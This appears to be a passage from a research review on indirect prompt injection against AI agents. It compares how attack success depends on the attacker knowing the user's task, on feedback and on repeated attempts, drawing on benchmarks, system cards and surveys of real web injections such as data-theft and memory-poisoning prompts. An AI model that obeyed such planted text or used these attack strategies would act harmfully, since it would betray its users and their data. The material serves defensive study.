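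The second factor could also be too high, because whoever wrote the attacks had seen the tasks. The researchers designed each task and attack together, using a language model to draft them, and then checked that the planted text relied only on what the attacker's role would know or could make up. But even without mentioning anything secret, a writer who has seen the task can choose the most promising angle, which a real seller would have to guess.

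On the other hand, the user requests in this benchmark make the attacks easier to resist. Each one specifies which record or policy should settle the decision, so that it is clear whether the planted text oversteps. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 explicitly rejected planted text, they cited that record or policy about 99% of the time. Real users probably specify this less often, so an agent would have less reason to doubt a seller's version of the rules.

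### When the injection is just a false statement

If the attacker wants the same kind of output as the user, the injection may not need an instruction. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing attacks and defences, demonstrated this with factual questions. The user wants an answer based on some retrieved text and the attacker wants that answer to be wrong, so the attacker can just add false information to the text. Geng and colleagues say that prompt injection reduces to disinformation in such cases.

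With no defence, the false information succeeded 81% of the time, and the share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 91% to 43%. With seven of the eight defences Geng and colleagues tried, the attack still succeeded 44% to 82% of the time. The eighth, Attention Tracker, cut the success rate to 1%, but it left the model unable to answer any of the questions even when there was no attack.

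Some of these defences had worked well on the same questions when the injection was an instruction. PISanitizer, which tries to remove injections from the text before the model uses it, reduced the success rate of plain injected instructions from 49% to 10%, but that of false information only from 81% to 67%. SecAlign++, a model trained to resist injections, reduced the rates to 5% for instructions and 58% for false information.

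Many defences try to stop the model from treating data as instructions, but that doesn't help when the attacker's aim matches the user's task. A false answer in a retrieved document is data, and a model that correctly treats it as data will still repeat it.

*Beyond Instruction Override* proposes asking whether the source has the authority to settle the point. In the refund case, the order record, not the buyer, determines the amount, so the buyer's false claim counts as an injection even if it is worded as a plain statement. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave for wanting a refund, a false reason would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the right source for that.

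This test works well inside a company or marketplace, where someone has decided which records are authoritative. It helps less with an open factual question, where two web pages may disagree and neither has special authority. Geng and colleagues suggest that defences will have to check the content itself, which is much harder than spotting instructions.

Planting false information also requires little knowledge of the user. An attacker who plants a false claim about a medicine doesn't need to know whether the user will ask for a summary, a comparison or a recommendation, but does have to guess the subject well enough that the claim will matter to the answer. Geng and colleagues matched the false information to the question and put it in the text the model read, so their 81%, like the 17% for task tampering, assumes a correct guess.

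### Letting the agent fill in the details

An attacker who knows nothing about the user can rely on the agent to supply the personal details. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, from October 2026, studies this with proactive agents, which make suggestions without being asked each time. The attacker is a provider who wants users to choose its product. It controls only the content attached to that product and can't see anything about the user, but the agent can read the user's notes or history as part of its normal work.

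The provider's text is the same for every user. It directs the agent to favour the product, relate it to the user's needs, and offer help with the next steps. The agent then produces a personal sales pitch that the provider couldn't have written.

The researchers used GPT-5 as the assistant and had six language models play the users. Each user chose among three products or declined them all. The researchers compared the provider's text with neutral content in three existing test environments.

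| Environment | Users who approved the product, neutral content | Users who approved the product, provider's text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 points |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 points |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 points |

Much of the gain in PARE came from the personal details. When GPT-5 also played the user, an instruction only to favour the product raised approval from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding an instruction to connect the product to the user's needs raised it to 79.9%. The same addition raised approval by 16.7 points in TGL and 4.9 in ProPerSim, where the agent already received the user's history automatically and used it without being told to.

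The researchers also tested whether the personal pitches did better just because they contained more detail. They showed simulated users 43 matched pairs of proposals from PARE. The users accepted 90.7% of the proposals that drew on personal details and 55.8% of those that didn't. Expanding the impersonal proposals to more than twice their length raised acceptance only to 60.5%. Knowledge of the user therefore made a large difference, but the attacker didn't need that knowledge.

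Hofer and colleagues noted that universal injections already rely on the agent's input for details such as the format for calling tools. Here the agent also supplies facts about the user. An attacker's ignorance protects the user less if the agent has the missing information and will use it for the attacker.

These approval rates don't predict what real people would do, because the users were simulated and the provider's product always met their basic requirements. Approval was lower when the product was worse than its rivals. The provider had also guessed the task correctly in every case, since the user was always choosing among products of the right kind. The researchers didn't test a provider who knew the user, so the results don't show how much that knowledge would have helped.

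### What real attackers seem to know

Most injections that researchers have found on public web pages are generic. In 2026, Google reported searching Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Google's researchers looked for well-known injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each passage, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, business promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away from a site, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files.

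The examples that Google describes mostly address any AI system that reads the page, and they show no sign that the author knew what a particular user had asked for. The most elaborate was a promotional text that seemed to come from automated marketing software. Google found few signs of the more advanced attacks that security researchers had published, and thought many of the authors were individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

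The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August, criminals were developing tools for injecting AI agents.

However, Google's method would miss most tailored injections because it searches for stock phrases, and a false refund rule or a made-up test result contains none. Google acknowledges that it may have missed less common wordings. The archive also leaves out most social media and can't include private emails or shared documents, whose authors often know a good deal about the reader.

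Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the same archive for 3,963 known phrases. They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Results from two other search services brought the total to roughly 15,400 injections, 95% of which came from 54 templates. About 99% tried to replace the model's task outright, but this figure is hard to interpret because many of the search phrases were themselves commands to drop the current task.

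The aims of these injections were more specific than their wording. Text aimed at AI search engines promoted products or websites, while text aimed at hiring systems praised a job candidate. Injections that tried to extract secrets mainly targeted customer-support agents, which may have access to private data. The attackers had evidently thought about what kind of system would read the page and what it would be doing, even if they then reused a standard command.

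Few of the injections were serious attacks on users. Khodayari and colleagues found that the largest group, about 8,900, was mostly meant to make the model produce nonsense or otherwise disrupt it. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material and 3,100 to expose bots, with some overlap between categories. Only 48 promoted a job candidate, and 13 were meant to steal data.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials on 13 models to see whether the injections worked. Smaller models reading plain text obeyed most often, at up to 8% of the time. When the input kept the web page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. But the trials only asked models to summarize web pages. An injection written for a hiring system might work better on a system that is actually ranking candidates, which these trials couldn't detect.

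Some real attacks rely much more on predicting the task. In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam advert with hidden text aimed at AI systems that review adverts. The scammer could predict without inside information that such a system would decide whether to approve the advert. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working advert reviewer.

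The security company Zscaler found two more campaigns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026). One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Coding agents often look up documentation, so the first attacker could guess both what an agent would search for and why. Both attackers used what they could foresee to make an agent more likely to follow the site's instructions, and also more likely to read the site in the first place, by working to rank it high in search results.

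A company can know the user's task in advance by writing the request itself. Microsoft (2026) found that companies were putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button sends the user's AI assistant a ready-made request, which includes an instruction meant to store a lasting preference for the company in the assistant's memory. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The company doesn't know what users will ask later, but it can expect that some will eventually want a recommendation in its line of business.

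## How much does success depend on the user's request itself?

The same injection can succeed far more often on some requests than on others, and an attacker benefits from this without knowing what users have asked for. For example, the same malicious code hidden in a public software project succeeds more often when users ask their agents to run the project's tests than when they ask for a bug fix.

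Large differences between requests therefore don't show that knowing the request would help. Suppose the user might set task C or task D, and the attacker has two injections to choose from:

| Injection | Success on C | Success on D |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Task C is much more vulnerable than task D, but the strong injection is the better choice for both. An attacker would choose it with or without knowing the task, so the task-knowledge gap is zero. Conversely, knowing the task can help even when tasks are equally vulnerable. In the earlier example, the best injection for each of tasks A and B succeeded 60% of the time, yet knowing the task raised the attacker's success rate by 20 percentage points when both tasks were equally likely.

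### Running tests and fixing bugs

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Beyond the Payload*, varied the request given to coding agents while keeping the attack much the same. Their benchmark, CIPR, uses 20 real open-source projects, to which they added code that sends a file from the user's computer to the attacker. The attacker can change anything in the project but doesn't know the user's request. The main experiment used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. It combined four tasks with four phrasings of the request, three sets of extra instructions and two ways of hiding the code, for a total of 1,920 runs.

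| User's request | Where the code was | ASR | Runs in which the agent warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and start the project | Configuration file | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% | 1.3% |

Zhu and colleagues report a 4.5-fold difference between tasks, but their figures give a 5.3-fold difference between running the tests and fixing a bug. That comparison is fair in one respect, because the malicious code was in a test file for both tasks. The installation task is harder to compare with the rest because its malicious code was in a configuration file.

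The request probably mattered so much because it determined whether the agent ran the attacker's code. An agent that runs a project's tests will execute whatever the test files contain, as a human programmer would, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade it. In the testing runs without extra instructions, the attack succeeded 44.7% of the time. The agent read the poisoned file in 72.3% of these runs, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those, or about 37% of the total. In nearly 8% of runs, then, the attack worked even though the agent never read the file. The experiment therefore partly measures the effect of ordinary malicious software, and the fivefold difference may not carry over to injections that have to persuade the agent.

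The agent's own judgement also had some effect. After reading the poisoned file, it warned the user in 35.7% of installation runs but only 11.3% of testing runs. Zhu and colleagues think the agent treats a configuration file as something to check and a test file as something to run. The task and the type of file changed together, so it is unclear which made the agent more careful. Warnings often came too late. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.5% to 14.8%, but the ASR stayed at about 22%.

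Running the tests was the most vulnerable task on all four combinations of agent and model that the researchers tried, but the size of the difference varied. With OpenCode, another coding agent, the attack succeeded in 13.1% of testing runs and 12.2% of installation runs. OpenCode was also using GPT-5.4, so changing the agent but not the model cut the success rate on the testing task from 44.7% to 13.1%, almost as large a drop as switching from testing to bug fixing.

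### Requests that leave the action open

An agent may also be easier to attack when the user leaves more decisions to outside content. To examine this, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts AgentDojo's user tasks into three groups. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user has typed out. Other requests name the action but leave some details open, such as paying a bill that gives the amount and payee. In the most open requests, even the action depends on outside content, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

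The researchers used three of AgentDojo's four workplaces, leaving out Workspace because the agents so often failed to complete either task there. With AgentDojo's standard injection and no defence, the success rate rose steeply as requests became more open:

| Model | Fully specified (127 cases) | Details open (238 cases) | Action open (24 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 63.9% | 87.5% |
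| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.2% | 54.6% | 83.3% |

This makes sense, because an agent told to do whatever is on a list has little basis for rejecting an item that an attacker has added. But part of the difference between the groups is due to differences between workplaces. Only four user tasks left the action open, and three of them are in Slack, which was already AgentDojo's most vulnerable workplace when Debenedetti and colleagues tested GPT-4o. None of the 17 fully specified tasks are in Slack, and 13 are in Travel.

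Banking is the only one of the three workplaces with all types of request. Injections that Ma and colleagues had optimised against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded there in 66.7% of cases when the request left the action open, 23.2% when it left details open and 13.9% when it specified everything. These rates follow the expected order within a single workplace, but the 66.7% represents six successes in nine cases, all from the same user task.

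The attacker in these optimised attacks doesn't see the user's request. It looks for one injection that works across all the requests that lead an agent to read the same content, and it learns only how many times each attempt succeeded. Its injections still succeeded most often when the user had left the action open. PIGuard, a filter that removes suspicious sentences before the agent reads them, had stopped the standard injection completely on GPT-4o-mini. The optimised injections got past it in 54.2% of cases when the action was open and 17.3% when it was fully specified.

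Ma and colleagues then repeated the comparison on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 60 user tasks in three areas (GitHub, shopping and daily life). GitHub and shopping showed the same pattern. Across all attacks and defences, the success rate for fully specified requests was at most 25.4% in GitHub and 15.3% in shopping, while for requests with an open action it reached 77.8% in both. Shopping has only one open-action request, so its 77.8% is seven successes in nine cases.

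The pattern didn't appear in the daily life area, which has more requests with an open action than any other area in either benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the success rate there was above 66% for all three types of request. In the researchers' logs, the agent made similar tool calls whatever the type of request, so it encountered injections about equally often. Its behaviour varied more between types in the other areas. If that explanation is right, open requests may be vulnerable elsewhere partly because they lead the agent to read more of the attacker's text, and not only because they make it more likely to follow the instructions in it.

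### Do more specific instructions help?

If open requests are risky, users might protect themselves by giving more detail. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) compares three levels of detail on 65 cases adapted from RedTeamCUA. In the generic version, the user asks the agent to install the package discussed in a certain thread. In the loose version, the user describes what the package should do, and in the specific version, the user names the package and gives the procedure. All the injections present a harmful action as something the agent must do before it can finish the user's task.

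| Model, with no added protection | Generic | Loose | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (at least one success in three runs) | 50.0% | 46.2% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (one run) | 42.9% | 38.5% | 36.0% |

Both models became slightly harder to attack as the instructions became more specific, and Seip and colleagues suggest that a vague instruction leaves the agent more room to follow the injected step. But the percentages imply only 14 generic cases, 26 loose ones and 25 specific ones. If one fewer attack on each model had succeeded in the generic cases, the generic rates would have been 42.9% and 35.7%, slightly below those for specific instructions.

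The researchers sampled the harmful actions and wordings instead of repeating the same ones at each level, so the groups also differed in other ways. Attack success varied much more by platform. The two models were hijacked in 76% and 67% of attacks on OwnCloud, a file-sharing service, but in only 13% to 38% on the other two platforms. A slightly different mix of platforms could therefore have produced the whole trend. Even if the trend is real, more than a third of attacks still succeeded when the user's instructions were specific, whereas the researchers' own protected agent was never hijacked at any level of detail.

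The coding experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests the opposite. They had a language model rewrite each request in several styles found in screenshots of real users' prompts. Very short, indirect requests lowered the overall ASR from 25.8% to 20.5%. Requests full of typos and vague wording left it almost unchanged, at 26.5%.

The researchers give two conflicting explanations for the effect of short requests. One is that the agent explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the malicious code, and the other is that it does less. The second seems more likely, because the agent warned users slightly less often after short requests. In one example, it used 37 commands instead of 52 and never ran the tests that contained the attacker's code.

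The reduction also came entirely from two of the four tasks. Averaged over the three sets of extra instructions, short requests lowered the ASR from about 29% to 13% for installation and from 51% to 42% for running tests. The rates for fixing bugs and adding features rose by one or two points. In those two tasks, the agent received the full description of the problem however the user phrased the request, so a short one didn't leave out much. An open request seems to increase the risk when it lets outside content determine the action, but to lower it when the agent responds by doing less work.

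### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also deal with an unclear request by asking the user to clarify. In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking makes the agent easier to attack. They took 728 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDojo and deleted one necessary detail from each request, usually by removing three or four words. For example, a question about the time of the user's next yoga class became a question about the next class. In the main comparison, they placed the injection either in a tool result while the agent worked on the full request, or in the reply to the agent's question about the shortened request.

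| Model | ASR, injection in a tool result | ASR, injection in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 resisted almost all of the attacks in both settings. The increases on the other models are large, but they don't show that an unclear request makes an agent easier to attack, because the injection also came from a different place. An agent that has just asked a question has good reason to trust the answer. An outsider would normally struggle to get text into that answer, but Sehwag and colleagues describe some ways it could happen. The agent might ask its question in a shared chat channel where other people can respond, or the user might copy an answer from a document that the attacker has altered.

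To separate these effects, the researchers also put the injection in an ordinary tool result after the agent had asked its question. The success rate rose by 2.3 to 5.0 points on the Gemini models, barely changed on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and fell on DeepSeek V3.2 and the two Qwen3 models. Asking a question therefore had no consistent effect on its own, and most of the increase in the main comparison seems to come from the attacker controlling the reply.

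Some of the attack's success may also come from knowing the task. Sehwag and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the user's request, but the language model that wrote the poisoned replies saw both the original request and the agent's question. Each reply contained the correct missing detail, with the attacker's demand built around it. A real attacker could do this only by learning the question or by relying on the user to pass on the hostile text along with a genuine answer.

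### When the type of injection matters more

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, the task made relatively little difference to whether attacks succeeded. The experiment covered 3,000 attacks across six kinds of industrial paperwork, and 65.1% succeeded. Average success rates by task ranged only from 59.0% for customs classification to 70.4% for quality-control reports and standardised product records. The type of injection mattered more, since false information succeeded much more often than attempts to override the model's instructions. The choice of model mattered most, with average success rates ranging from 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model to 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

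One large difference between tasks does not show in the averages, however. Injections that told the model to leave out information succeeded 27% of the time on maintenance work orders and 78% on quality-control reports. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* suggests that missing information may be more noticeable in some tasks than in others. The kind of document would therefore matter a good deal to an attacker who wanted to hide a defect, even though it would not matter much to the average attacker in this experiment.

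Larger benchmarks don't necessarily answer this question better. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 agents' command-line tasks, such as repairing software or setting up a server. Its 56 attack scenarios produced 26,220 attacked runs without defences. A language model judged that 19.6% of the attacks succeeded on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models.

The researchers ask the descriptive question of which task properties are associated with successful attacks. Their tasks differ in length, the tools they need and the places where an attacker can put text. They also test each task only with attacks compatible with it. If attacks succeed more often on server set-up than on software repair, any of these differences could be the reason.

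Their results on task length show that such associations can be misleading. Models that took more steps when nobody was attacking them tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.5. But within individual models the correlation was about zero, so the association probably reflects differences between the models rather than longer tasks giving an injection more chances to work.

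### What this means for knowing the task

Differences between tasks affect the task-knowledge gap only if they change which injection the attacker should choose. In the industrial experiment, false information was the most successful of the five types of injection on all six tasks. An attacker who would accept any of the five outcomes should therefore always plant false information, and knowing the task wouldn't improve that choice. The best false statement to plant could still depend on the task, so the gap may not be zero. An attacker with a fixed goal, such as hiding a defect, can't switch to the most successful type.

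The coding experiment also doesn't measure the gap, because Zhu and colleagues put the code in a configuration file for one task and a test file for the others, and didn't try each file with every task. An attacker who could change only one file might benefit from knowing which one the agent would run. But the attacker in this experiment can change any file in the project, so they could poison both without knowing the request.

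Ma and colleagues came closer to testing whether tailoring an injection helps. In one experiment on GPT-4o-mini with the PIGuard filter, they let the attacker optimise the injection separately for each user task, instead of seeing only the total number of successes across tasks. The largest improvement was in Travel, where the ASR rose from 8.6% to 15.7% (from 12 to 22 of 140 cases). Tailoring seems to have helped there, although the attacker learned from the results of its attempts, not from reading the request. Travel also gained most from a longer search without tailoring, so the original injections may have been far from the best available.

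An attacker who knows the request could also use it to choose victims instead of injections, a benefit that the task-knowledge gap doesn't measure. Across the four coding tasks, the attack succeeded in about 23% of runs. An attacker who targeted only users running tests would succeed 45.5% of the time with the same code. They would also give up every success on the other three tasks, so this would be worthwhile only if each attempt took substantial resources or was likely to expose them. An attacker who poisons a public project needs almost no extra resources to reach each additional victim, and so has little reason to be selective.

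## Does knowing the task matter more than being able to try again?

Being able to revise an injection and try again probably helps an attacker more than knowing the user's task, although no published experiment seems to separate the two. Knowing the task added almost nothing when Hofer and colleagues had a strong model write the injections. But in *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an attacker revise injections that had worked on at most 4% of tasks, and the success rate rose to at least 65% on six of seven models.

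Prior knowledge is what the attacker knows before the first attempt, such as the user's task. Feedback is what the attacker learns from the agent's response, and it only helps if they can try again. It ranges from whether the attack worked to a full record of what the agent read, wrote and did.

### A second attempt in place of knowledge

In the earlier example with tasks A and B, a single attempt succeeded 40% of the time with the general injection and 60% of the time with the one tailored to the user's task.

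Now suppose an attacker who doesn't know the task gets two attempts, and the user asks for the same thing both times. Both attempts with the general injection fail 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so at least one succeeds 64% of the time. The extra attempt helps slightly more than knowing the task, even if the attacker learns nothing from the first failure.

Feedback makes the second attempt more likely to succeed. If the agent's first response reveals the task, the attacker can start with the general injection and switch to the right tailored one if it fails. This succeeds 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76% of the time. An attacker who knew the task from the start would succeed 84% of the time with two attempts. Not knowing the task lowers the success rate by 20 points without feedback, and feedback recovers 12 of those points.

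Feedback can also reveal things that knowing the task can't, such as whether the agent ignored the injection, reported it to the user, or tried to obey and failed. What the attacker learns about the model stays useful longer than what they learn about the task, which helps only if the user makes a similar request next time.

Many of the attacks that researchers call tailored have both advantages. In the single-task search by Hofer and colleagues, for example, the attacker knew the task and also saw the agent's full response to each attempt at it. Several of the experiments discussed so far can be sorted by what the attacker had:

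| | No feedback from the case under attack | Feedback from the case under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Task unknown | Han and colleagues; Evtimov and colleagues (generic version) | Ma and colleagues (number of successes only) |
| Task known | Evtimov and colleagues (version naming the task); SAVOR | Hofer and colleagues (single-task search); Jain and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |

Evtimov and colleagues isolated the effect of prior knowledge fairly well, since neither of their attackers got feedback. None of these experiments isolates the effect of feedback in the same way, by giving it to only one of two attackers who both know the task.

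### How small chances add up

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the earlier formula for Success@N gives the attacker a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 87% in 200.

Developers' results can therefore look very different depending on how many attempts they allow an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, says the model resisted an automated attacker's indirect injections 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. These rates are averages per query. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 34% of the time.

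Real attempts are usually less independent than this. In February 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 against an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, without added safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Eight independent attempts at 17.8% each would have reached 79%.

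Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) shows the same thing for several newer models. The last column below is calculated from the success rate per attempt. All results are for 200 attempts per scenario, with extended thinking and without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success | Expected if all attempts had the same independent chance |
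|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5, graphical interface | 2.50% | 43% (6 of 14) | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.18% | 7% (1 of 14) | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 68% (27 of 40) | Over 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 18% (7 of 40) | 45% |

The main reason is probably that scenarios differ in difficulty. Claude Opus 5 followed five injections in 2,800 attempts through the graphical interface, all in the same scenario. The 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios all failed. Attempts by one attacker also tend to be similar, so a model that rejects the first may well reject the rest for the same reason.

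The simple formula is more accurate when there are few attempts and the success rate is very low. Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks that people wrote in public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. The attacker can try up to 15 of them per scenario but doesn't revise them. On Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a success rate of 0.4% with one attempt, 3.6% with 10 and 4.8% with 15. The formula gives about 5.8% for 15 independent attempts.

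On the same benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The conditions differed in that OpenAI used six more attacks and tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic's models ran without protections specific to prompt injection. But even without revising the attack, 15 attempts can turn a negligible risk into a noticeable one on some of these models.

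### Revising injections from real web pages

Chen and colleagues built their benchmark from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Of its 38,675 attacked pages, 32,187 contain an injection found on a real website. The researchers kept those injections unchanged, rewrote the surrounding text to protect privacy, and gave each page a user task and an attacker goal.

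They then sampled 1,024 tasks and attacked seven models on each, with up to 64 attempts per task. The first attempt used the original injection, and later attempts used versions revised by language models. The last column shows the success rate that 64 independent attempts would reach if each had the original injection's average chance of success on every task.

| Agent's model | Original injection, one attempt | With revision, up to 64 attempts | 64 independent attempts at the original rate |
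|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 85% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 31% |

The experiment didn't include an attacker who just repeated the original injection 64 times, so it's not obvious how much of the increase came from revision. The last column gives an upper limit for repetition, because it assumes every task is equally vulnerable. On GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, the revised injections succeeded far more often than this limit. The original rates on those models come from only five or six successes each, but doubling them would still leave the limit below the revised injections' success rates.

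On Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the revised injections barely beat the limit for repetition after 64 attempts, but they succeeded much sooner. Within eight attempts, they had succeeded on 78.91% of tasks, while repetition could have reached only about 28%. Successful attacks took about six attempts on average.

Claude Sonnet 5 is the exception. The attack succeeded against it on 314 tasks, well below the limit, and on 284 of those it also succeeded against all six other models. Sonnet 5 seems to have been vulnerable on a limited set of easy tasks, with further attempts on the rest mostly failing.

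The attacker's goal also made a large difference. When the agent only had to give a different answer, the attack succeeded 40.57% of the time on Sonnet 5 and 81.43% on GPT-5.5. When the agent had to change something, such as a file or a setting, the rates were 7.90% and 28.52%. On the other five models, attacks that required such a change still succeeded 59% to 91% of the time.

### What the simulated attacker could see

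The attacker in this experiment had the page, the user's task and the goal from the start. After each failure, it learned what the agent had answered and done, and which parts of the goal were still unmet. It couldn't see the agent's private data in advance, or change the user's task or the rest of the page. Each new attempt began from the same state, with the same user request and no changes left by earlier attempts.

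This design can't separate the effects of task knowledge and feedback, because Chen and colleagues never withheld either. The revised injections also probably had better writers than most of the originals, since the researchers used strong models such as Claude Opus 4.7. The original writers were writing for whatever agent visited the page. About a quarter of the injections in the full benchmark are in a different language from the page around them.

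Strict scoring also lowered the starting success rate, because an attack counted only if it achieved its whole goal. The original injections fully succeeded on only 2% of tasks in the main experiment. In a separate test that also counted partial obedience, Claude Sonnet 5 followed the injection on at least a fifth of pages. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the agent in the separate test had instructions not to pause for confirmation, but some of the revisions may have turned partial successes into complete ones.

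Withholding the task from the attacker would probably have made little difference to the final success rates. The agent's answer to the first attempt would usually reveal what the user had asked for, and the attacker would have 63 more attempts to use that information. Task knowledge would matter more to an attacker who has only one or two attempts, or who learns only whether the attack worked.

### Practice before the first attempt

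An attacker can also practise on a similar system before attacking the real user. The feedback gives them prior knowledge, though mostly about the model and not the user.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 through the graphical interface with two versions of Gray Swan's attacker. With extended thinking off, the older version succeeded on 0.29% of first attempts and in 7.14% of scenarios within 200 attempts. A stronger version, optimised against Claude models, succeeded on 20.0% of first attempts, so it did better with one attempt than the older version did with 200. Within 200 attempts, it succeeded in 85.7% of scenarios.

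Preparation made a similar difference in coding. Gray Swan trained an attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it on Claude Fable 5.1 in the same scenarios, where it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. Anthropic reports that a version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Both attackers were trained on the test scenarios, so they had task knowledge as well as feedback from other models.

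These two rates provide little evidence about Fable 5.1 itself, because a cybersecurity safety filter sent most of the coding requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every success by the stronger attacker came from a request that Opus 4.8 handled, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack. The rates are still useful for comparing the two attackers, since both faced the same combination of models and filter.

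In February, Anthropic reported that no coding attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, even with 200 attempts per scenario. But the September attackers often succeeded against Opus 4.8, a later model. The February result may therefore have depended on which attacker Anthropic used, and it isn't good evidence that coding agents are safe from repeated attempts.

### What feedback do real attackers get?

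Anthropic calls its coding and graphical-interface tests deliberately permissive. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that every further attempt makes detection more likely. The point about system details applies much better to a company's internal agent than to a consumer product, because an attacker can practise on a popular email assistant using their own account. They would still have to guess what the real user will ask and what else is in the inbox.

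Practising on the wrong version also puts the attacker at a disadvantage. In one of its browser tests, Anthropic tried attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 on later models, ten times in each of 110 simulated environments. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts on Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.28% on Claude Sonnet 5. With the product's strongest safeguards on, none succeeded against either model. An attacker who practised on the current product, safeguards included, might do better.

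Once the real attack begins, the attacker usually gets much less useful feedback. If a stolen document arrives, the attacker knows that the injection worked. If nothing arrives, the user may never have asked about email, the agent may have ignored the injection, or a filter may have removed it. The attacker can't tell which, and each would call for a different response. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker saw what went wrong every time.

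Some attackers can see whether an attack worked because of their role. A seller in a marketplace dispute learns whether the buyer got a refund, and an advertiser learns whether a reviewing system approved the advert. These attackers can often predict the task too, so in practice they may have both advantages. But they see only the decision, not the agent's reasoning, and a seller can't replay the same dispute 64 times.

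An attacker who sends the same email to many people doesn't need feedback or knowledge of anyone's task. If the agents of 10,000 people read the email, an injection that works on 0.21% of those people would succeed about 21 times on average.

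## Which defences depend on the attacker not knowing the task?

Few defences openly assume that the attacker doesn't know the user's task. Several depend on this indirectly, because they look for text or actions unrelated to the task, which an attacker who knows the task can avoid more easily. Defences that restrict what the agent can do, whatever it reads, should in principle work just as well against an attacker who has a copy of the request.

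### Spotting text that doesn't belong

A detector is a separate, usually small model that checks text for injections before the agent reads it. Developers can also train the agent's own model to resist injections by giving it many examples with planted instructions and rewarding answers that ignore them. StruQ and SecAlign are two well-known ways to do this. Detectors and models trained this way are both limited by their training examples, which are mostly blunt commands to drop the current task.

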